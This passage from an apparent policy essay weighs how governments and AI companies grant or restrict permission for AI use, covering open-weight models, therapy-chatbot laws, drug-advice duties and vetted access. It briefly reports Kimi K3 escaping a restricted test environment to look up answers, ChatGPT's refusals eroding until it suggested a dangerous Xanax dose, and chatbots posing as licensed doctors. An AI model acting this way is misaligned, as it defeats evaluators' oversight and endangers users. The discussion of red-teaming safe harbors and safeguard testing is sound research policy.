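A recent series of attacks in South Korea supports him. In late September and early October, someone breached several large banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use would not have affected this attacker.

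Such a ban could even harm oversight. It would end use at companies like Airbnb, which can keep records and answer questions from Congress, while people who answer to nobody would keep using the models. Total use would fall, but so would the share of it under oversight.

But the committees also worry that American companies will come to depend on models shaped by the Chinese government, as small telephone companies once depended on Huawei's cheap equipment. Congress later created a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The committees also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when requests mentioned politically sensitive topics. These harms would fall on law-abiding companies, most of which would obey a ban.

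Disclosure might address many of these risks with fewer drawbacks. If a product's bill of materials names the model inside it, a hospital can choose a different product, and the government can warn everyone affected when researchers discover a flaw. The committees' proposal to allow most private use but prohibit use in sensitive places is close to conditional legalization. Disclosure's main weakness is that a company can report only what it knows. If its supplier has renamed a Chinese model and sold it as an original product, the company's bill of materials will be wrong.

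DoorDash's answers suggest that dependence on Chinese models varies a lot. The company said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one inside a larger system might take up to six months. A regulator could therefore begin with systems that are hard to replace.

### Keeping dangerous models off major platforms

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the government should test open models and ban those that prove dangerous. He agrees with opponents of bans that banning open models as a group would be a terrible idea. But he rejects their frequent argument that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only people who obey the law. He argues that the government could enforce a ban on dangerous models through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies.

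MacCarthy is right that a ban can be useful without being complete. Very large models are hard to run without expensive hardware, which most people would have to rent. If major hosts refused to run a dangerous model and major sites removed it, fewer people could use it. This would most affect impulsive or unskilled criminals, who are less likely to find it elsewhere.

It would do less to stop well-funded attackers, who could keep private copies or use foreign servers. MacCarthy acknowledges that companies outside American jurisdiction are the main problem and proposes cooperation with China. If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, stopping 90 percent of potential attackers might not be enough, as the earlier calculation about rare catastrophes showed.

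The two objections about displacement therefore apply to different groups. Restrictions on hosts probably wouldn't drive many ordinary businesses into hiding, because they want reliable service and don't want to break the law. The most dangerous users were already hidden or had good reason to hide. A restriction could make their attacks more expensive, but neither a ban nor permission would make them report to a regulator.

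In August, the US government was testing some powerful models under a voluntary program that apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy considers this a mistake, and the case for testing open models is at least as strong as for closed ones, since a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Evaluators need to test what a model can do without its safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests during a test may answer all of them once someone disables those safeguards. Even then, a harmful answer is only partial evidence of what the model can do. MacCarthy recounts that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI got an altered Chinese model to answer a question about producing a virus, but that doesn't show whether the model's instructions would have worked.

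### Permission that cannot be withdrawn

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could interrupt access to a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to let any foreigner use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality, so it abruptly disabled both models worldwide. The shutdown hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, but it was possible because the models were closed.

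*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment in August and looked up a test's answers online. Moonshot had already published the model's weights, so it could try to correct this behavior in later models but not in the copies people had downloaded.

Permission to release weights therefore can't be granted on a trial basis, as permission for a workplace chatbot can. The break-even calculation has to be right in advance, even though the developer doesn't know how many people will use the model or what they will do to it.

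A developer could learn more by first offering the model through its own service for several months, watching for misuse, and publishing the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. NTIA calls this a staged release. Moonshot did something similar with both models, but with very short stages. It made K3.1 Pro available through its service on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4, which left at most 12 days to notice problems. AISI planned to test K3 only after its weights were public, when a bad result could no longer prevent the release.

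A longer first stage also has drawbacks. Users who need to keep data on their own servers would have to wait, and a competitor might release a similar model in the meantime. The company would see only what people do while it is watching, and someone planning an attack would have good reason to wait until the weights are released.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

Leading American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection to companies that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

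Antitrust protection is an attractive incentive because the government could withdraw it from a company that skipped an evaluation, whereas it can't recall a released model. American models would also serve as an approved substitute for Chinese ones, which the Manhattan Institute describes as easier to jailbreak.

The substitute would have to be good enough for people to switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones overall. If American companies released only year-old models, most users would probably stay with the Chinese ones. Releasing three-month-old models would attract more users but give defenders less time to prepare.

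A company could partly avoid this conflict by removing dangerous abilities before releasing a model. A model can be excellent at customer service without being able to hack into a bank. Removing dangerous abilities from a coding model is harder, because the same skills help people write software and attack it.

A company that would rather keep its models closed also has little reason to make them pass the evaluation. If it could keep its antitrust protection when they failed, it might release nothing. It would have a strong reason to press for lenient tests if it lost that protection when they failed. A fixed schedule would add to that pressure, since a delay would disappoint developers who had planned around a release.

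Even if the trade worked as intended, it would give the government little new information about what people do with the models, because an American model on a private computer sends back no more data about its use than a Chinese one. The government would get evaluators' results, and the models people use could become safer. Open models would also become better and more plentiful, so total use would probably rise.

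### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce harm before releasing K3.1 Pro, an upgraded version of K3, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

Moonshot tested this restriction's effect by training another version without it. Constantin reports that the unrestricted version completed 90.5 percent of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version completed 81 percent. K3 had completed 33.3 percent.

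This kind of safeguard suits open-weight models because it applies to every copy, even those run by people who would never register or allow monitoring. In the break-even formula, this means coverage is complete from the start. The safeguard may also be more durable than refusal training, which AISI says people can often reverse easily. Someone could still try to teach the model the missing skills, but that should take more effort than removing a refusal.

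The cut apparently made the model little less useful for ordinary work. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, almost the same as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Defenders also lose some help, because finding flaws to fix them requires many of the same skills, but they can use closed models that are better at it.

The reduction was small. If harm were proportional to the test score, harm per use would fall by about 10 percent, and an increase in use of about 12 percent would cancel the gain. The score is only a rough guide to harm, and the tasks that the released model failed may have been the hardest and most dangerous. But a model that can still exploit four out of five flaws is useful to an attacker.

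Releasing K3.1 Pro was safer than releasing the unrestricted version, but it made an attacker's success rate on these tasks about 2.4 times as high as it would have been if K3 had remained Moonshot's best open model. The additional training raised the hacking score by about 57 points, and removing attack data lowered it by fewer than 10.

Attackers could also choose a different model. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so for an attacker choosing between the two models, Moonshot's restraint lowered the best available score from 90.5 percent to 85.7 percent. The benefit would be much larger only if other developers made similar cuts, and even then people could keep using the copies of V4.1-Flash they already had.

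## What lawmakers and labs demand in return for permission

Moonshot decided for itself how much hacking ability to remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a government or AI company that grants permission can set terms for other people. Such terms differ in who may do what, what those people must disclose, who checks, and how the permission ends. In 2025, Illinois and Utah set very different terms for chatbots that people use for mental health.

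### Illinois and Utah

Many people who want a therapist can't easily find one. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla). *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (Ibarra, 2026) cites some estimates that one in eight teenagers and young adults use chatbots for mental health help.

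In August 2025, Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI to schedule appointments or keep notes, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions.

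Utah allows companies to offer mental health chatbots directly to the public. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI before the first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell what users type or use it to choose which products to advertise to them.

In Utah, a company whose chatbot acts like a therapist has a defense against a charge of practicing without a license if it writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company tests the chatbot, and how it responds when a user is in immediate danger.

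| | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do what | Licensed professionals may use AI for support tasks, but nobody may offer therapy by AI alone | Companies may offer mental health chatbots to the public |
| What they must disclose | To clients, the use of AI on recorded sessions | To users, that the chatbot is AI; to the state, a safety policy if the company wants the defense |
| Who checks | The state's licensing department | The state's consumer protection division, while companies arrange their own safety reviews |
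| How permission ends | Companies have no permission to lose, but face fines of up to $10,000 per violation | Courts can order a company to stop, and fines run up to $2,500 per violation |

Utah learns less from this exchange than it could. The company has to keep records about its training data and safety work, but it files only the policy, its name and address, and the chatbot's name. It doesn't have to tell the state how many people use the chatbot, what the tests found or whether anyone came to harm. It can do its regular safety reviews internally. The public may learn even less because, as MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* points out, the company doesn't have to publish the policy.

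Utah's companies describe their own products, much as owners described their own buildings in Turkey's building amnesty. Turkey canceled demolition orders as soon as owners paid, but a Utah company has to prove that it was following its policy at the time of the alleged violation, so a policy that it ignores gives it no protection. However, this check takes place only after someone brings a case, which may be after a user has been hurt.

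### What the Illinois ban reaches

The Illinois act punishes only providers, so a person who tells ChatGPT about their depression doesn't violate it. It is less clear whether OpenAI would violate it by letting ChatGPT answer. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked whether companies could comply simply by adding disclaimers, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*.

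The ban may therefore mainly remove products that call themselves therapy. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that one of them, Ash, blocked users in Illinois pending clearer rules. Some of its users may have switched to a general-purpose chatbot not designed for therapy. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that there was probably no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support.

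Even so, the ban could reduce the risk that legalization makes unsafe practices seem legitimate. People might trust a chatbot more if it calls itself a licensed therapist, so removing that label could make them more careful even if they keep using it. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) also said the law would protect the jobs of thousands of mental health workers. That may be a legitimate aim, but it is separate from making patients safer.

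Enforcement depends on complaints, but someone who likes a chatbot that encourages their delusions is unlikely to report it. There seem to be no public reports of penalties under the act. Outcome data seem to be missing for both states. Neither law requires officials to publish complaints or injuries, so several more years might not reveal which approach is safer.

Pennsylvania's experience suggests that suing one company doesn't quickly change the others. The state sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed doctor. The following month, a reporter got chatbots on five other sites to give false Pennsylvania medical license numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). The reporter sometimes had to write the description that made the chatbot a doctor, so the test shows what the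 sites allow rather than how often users meet a fake doctor. A month is also little time for a lawsuit to have an effect.

### Research exemptions and outside audits

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly to amend the Illinois act would require much more information than Utah does. It would let academic medical centers study AI-assisted therapy alongside human care under an exemption. An ethics board would have to approve each study, and licensed professionals would have to be ready to step in. The center would have to register the study and report the number of participants and any serious harm every year. A center that passed off a commercial service as research would lose the exemption and couldn't seek another for at least two years. The state would evaluate the results by July 2029, and the exemption would expire in January 2030 unless legislators renewed it.

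These terms address most of the problems with earlier amnesties, because the state would learn about harm and would have a deadline for deciding whether to continue. But they would cover only research patients, a tiny share of the people who confide in chatbots. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth trade group, also pointed out that patients could use software while researchers were developing it but would lose access once the Food and Drug Administration cleared it. The bill has made little progress. A hearing set for March 27, 2026 was canceled, and the bill went back to the Rules Committee that day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026).

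Other states have mostly followed Illinois. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee's law only forbids advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), so "ban" is too strong a word for it.

California's legislature passed a similar restriction by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The year before, he had vetoed limits on minors' use of companion chatbots, arguing in his veto message that California couldn't prepare young people for AI by keeping them from using it altogether (quoted in PYMNTS, 2025).

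In September 2026, however, Newsom signed a law that permits companion chatbots for minors on stricter terms. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that operators must have independent child safety audits and that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. Both terms improve on Utah's. An outside auditor can find a problem before anyone is hurt, and the right to sue gives families a reason to bring forward evidence that the state would otherwise never see. The audits could still be weak if operators choose and pay auditors who want to be hired again.

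### Whether chatbots should answer questions about drugs

In November 2023, Sam Nelson, a California teenager, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based drug, he could take to get high without overdosing. The chatbot refused and suggested that he talk to a health professional. He kept coming back over the next 18 months, and the refusals weakened, according to chat logs described in Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*. ChatGPT began suggesting doses and once told him, "Hell yes, let's go full trippy mode."

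Nelson died in May 2025, at 19, from an overdose involving alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Hours earlier, ChatGPT had warned him that it was dangerous to combine Xanax with the kratom he had taken, then suggested a dose of Xanax anyway. His parents sued OpenAI a year later.

A legal proposal from 2026 would neither forbid chatbots to discuss drugs nor leave them free to give such answers. It would hold AI companies to duties that American courts already impose on pharmacists. Three cases show what these duties involve:

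- In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacy's computer held a record of a customer's allergy. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the pharmacy had a duty to warn the customer or her doctor about a drug that could trigger it.
- In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer comes back unreasonably fast.
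- In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a pharmacy that had taken on the job of explaining a drug's side effects had to do so completely.

A chatbot under similar duties would warn a user who mentions two drugs that are dangerous together, and it would detect when a user's questions become riskier. It could explain the signs of an overdose or how to test drugs for fentanyl, but it would refuse to suggest a dose of a dangerous combination or help someone buy or make drugs. In Nelson's case, it would have refused to suggest a dose of Xanax, explained that his nausea might be a warning sign, and told him how to reach Poison Control.

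The argument for answering is that people who get a refusal will ask someone else, perhaps a stranger on a forum who knows less. This is plausible, but no published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse such questions, where people then turn, or which kind of response leads to less harm. Nelson's history supports both sides, since the first refusal didn't stop him from using drugs and the later answers encouraged him to take more. His case can't show what he would have done if the chatbot had always refused or had followed the pharmacists' rules.

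A strong objection is that an answer can look like approval. Brenda Curtis of the National Institutes of Health helped run a 2024 study in which clinicians often rated AI answers to questions about substance use as warm and high-quality. Some of those answers contained dangerous errors, such as endorsing withdrawal at home when the person needed medical supervision. Curtis told Filter that users trust such answers because they sound credible. Needle exchanges have no comparable problem because they supply clean needles, whereas a chatbot can talk with a user for hours and adopt their tone.

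The pharmacists' rules would deal with part of this objection. A warning followed by a dose suggests that someone has accounted for the danger, and under the reasoning in *Cottam* such a partial warning could be worse than silence. But even accurate answers might make drug use seem more normal. The proposal's response, that decades of research have found no increase in drug use from harm reduction, overstates the evidence. Packham found signs of more or riskier opioid use, as did Doleac and Mukherjee, although other researchers dispute these results.

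The proposal also excludes extensive logging of conversations. People often ask a chatbot about drugs because they don't want a record, and monitoring could drive them away. Instead, outside auditors would send the chatbot test questions, look for both dangerous answers and needless refusals, and publish the results. These audits are meant to make each answer safer (condition 3) while revealing little about who uses drugs or what happens to them (condition 2).

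The two aims partly conflict, because a company can't notice that someone's questions have become riskier over 18 months unless it keeps some record of them. It might store only a short risk summary, or let users choose whether the chatbot remembers, but either would make some dangerous patterns harder to spot.

The pharmacist in *Hooks* could stop the customer's supply by refusing a refill, but ChatGPT couldn't keep Nelson from taking Xanax by refusing to discuss it. So the duty to warn probably carries over from pharmacists to chatbots better than the duty to refuse does.

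A more limited tool may avoid some of these problems. Drugbot, built by the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, discusses only drugs and gives no independent advice about medication or medical detox. If it detects signs of overdose risk or a first injection, it directs users to services staffed by people. The developers limited it to professionals at first and released an early public version in December 2023. Filter reports no figures on whether Drugbot's users have fewer overdoses. People who already use ChatGPT for homework and other tasks may also never look for a separate tool.

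Families might be able to enforce duties like these without a new law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI's developer over the suicide of a 14-year-old. But setting terms through lawsuits is slow, and each suit comes only after someone has been harmed.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision before general release. Dunphey (2025) reports that Utah created an AI office in 2024 to run a similar program, and that mental health soon emerged as a promising area. The EU's AI Act requires each member country to set up or join a sandbox.

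Under Article 57 of the Act, the company and the regulator agree on a plan for the tests. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, the regulator can't fine it for breaking the Act. The company remains liable for any damage it causes others. This division is sensible because it lets the company admit a problem without risking a fine, while keeping the public from bearing the cost.

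During the tests, the company must report whatever the agreed plan and the sandbox's rules require. Afterward, the regulator writes a report on the tests and their results, which the company can use to help show that its product complies with the law. The regulator can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

The regulator can therefore learn far more about each product than Utah learns from a filed policy. But a sandbox covers only companies that apply, and those will probably be the ones that already want to comply. It also suits products that haven't reached the market yet. It would do little about an employee who already runs OpenClaw on a work laptop, because that employee has no product to launch and gains nothing from a regulator's report.

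### Permission to test for forbidden content

In Britain, it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, so a developer might break the law by testing whether its model can produce them. In November 2025, the British government proposed amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize testers, such as AI developers and child protection organizations, to run these checks. The power would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

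This form of permission is more likely than most to meet the four conditions. Only a few named organizations may do the testing, so it shouldn't lead to much growth in use. Developers can use the results to fix flaws before release, whereas under a ban without exceptions, everyone would learn of those flaws when criminals exploited them. The testers do need strict rules for storing and destroying what they produce. The scheme's main limit is that it permits testing without requiring it, so a careless developer can release an unchecked model.

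Independent researchers face a similar obstacle in AI companies' terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who tries anyway could lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows the usual rules for reporting flaws.

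The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. One solution is for universities or other independent bodies to vet researchers in advance, since a company that did all the vetting itself could turn away its critics. Anyone who lost access by mistake would have a right of appeal.

These promises would cover deliberate rule-breaking, which the aviation waiver excludes. The moral hazard seems manageable as long as researchers have to report what they find and avoid harming anyone. Someone who extracts instructions for an attack and tells nobody wouldn't qualify. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

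### Vetted access to Claude Mythos 5.2

AI companies can also require customers to get permission before using a particular version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model, released in November 2026. Fable, which is generally available, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

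The arrangement makes sense because the same request can be helpful or harmful depending on who makes it. A security team may need a working attack to prove that a flaw in its own software is serious. If Fable refused, the team might switch to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no outside company would see its requests. With Mythos, Anthropic knows which organization is asking and can end that organization's access if something goes wrong.

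Vetting also has drawbacks. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply, ten of them intend harm, and vetting catches nine of those ten. The remaining one gets a more dangerous tool than it could have had if the same safeguards applied to everyone. Whether the benefits to the 990 legitimate organizations justify this depends on how much damage one attacker could do, so the answer may be different for stolen passwords than for a dangerous virus. Approving an organization also does little to vet each employee who will use the account.

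Anthropic decides who qualifies and also earns money from the customers it approves. An outside reviewer could check a sample of its decisions, including rejections, because a freelance researcher who finds flaws in software may have no organization to apply through. If many such people turn to open-weight models, vetting will give Anthropic much less information about everyone else than about established companies.

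### The EU's ban on nudification apps

EU lawmakers banned nudification apps, which alter photographs of clothed people to make them appear naked, even as they relaxed the rules for other uses of AI. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It came from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

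A license for nudification apps would fail condition 3. A student who makes a fake nude image of a classmate has wronged that classmate even if the app recorded the request and showed the student a notice that the image was AI-generated. Records might help the police identify the student, but they wouldn't make the image harmless. In the break-even formula, *a* is close to zero, so almost any growth in use would increase total harm.

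The people hurt by nudification apps never agreed to take part, and they also get nothing in return. By contrast, a person who confides in a chatbot takes on most of the risk themselves and may have no therapist available. Hacking tools can hurt strangers, but defenders need them to find flaws. Stopping nudification apps sacrifices little of value. Some adults might want to alter photos of themselves, but an app can't easily tell whether the person in a photo has consented or is an adult.

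Britain's testing scheme shows that a ban on use can coexist with a narrow permission to investigate. An authorized tester may produce a forbidden image to find out whether a model needs fixing, because fixing it can prevent many more such images.

Some people will evade the EU's ban, as Civitai's users did when they moved banned image models to another site. But the ban could stop teenagers who would use an app on impulse but wouldn't set up a model themselves. The ban is days old, so nobody can yet measure how many people it has stopped. Researchers could compare reports from schools and victims before and after December 2026 with those from similar countries outside the EU.
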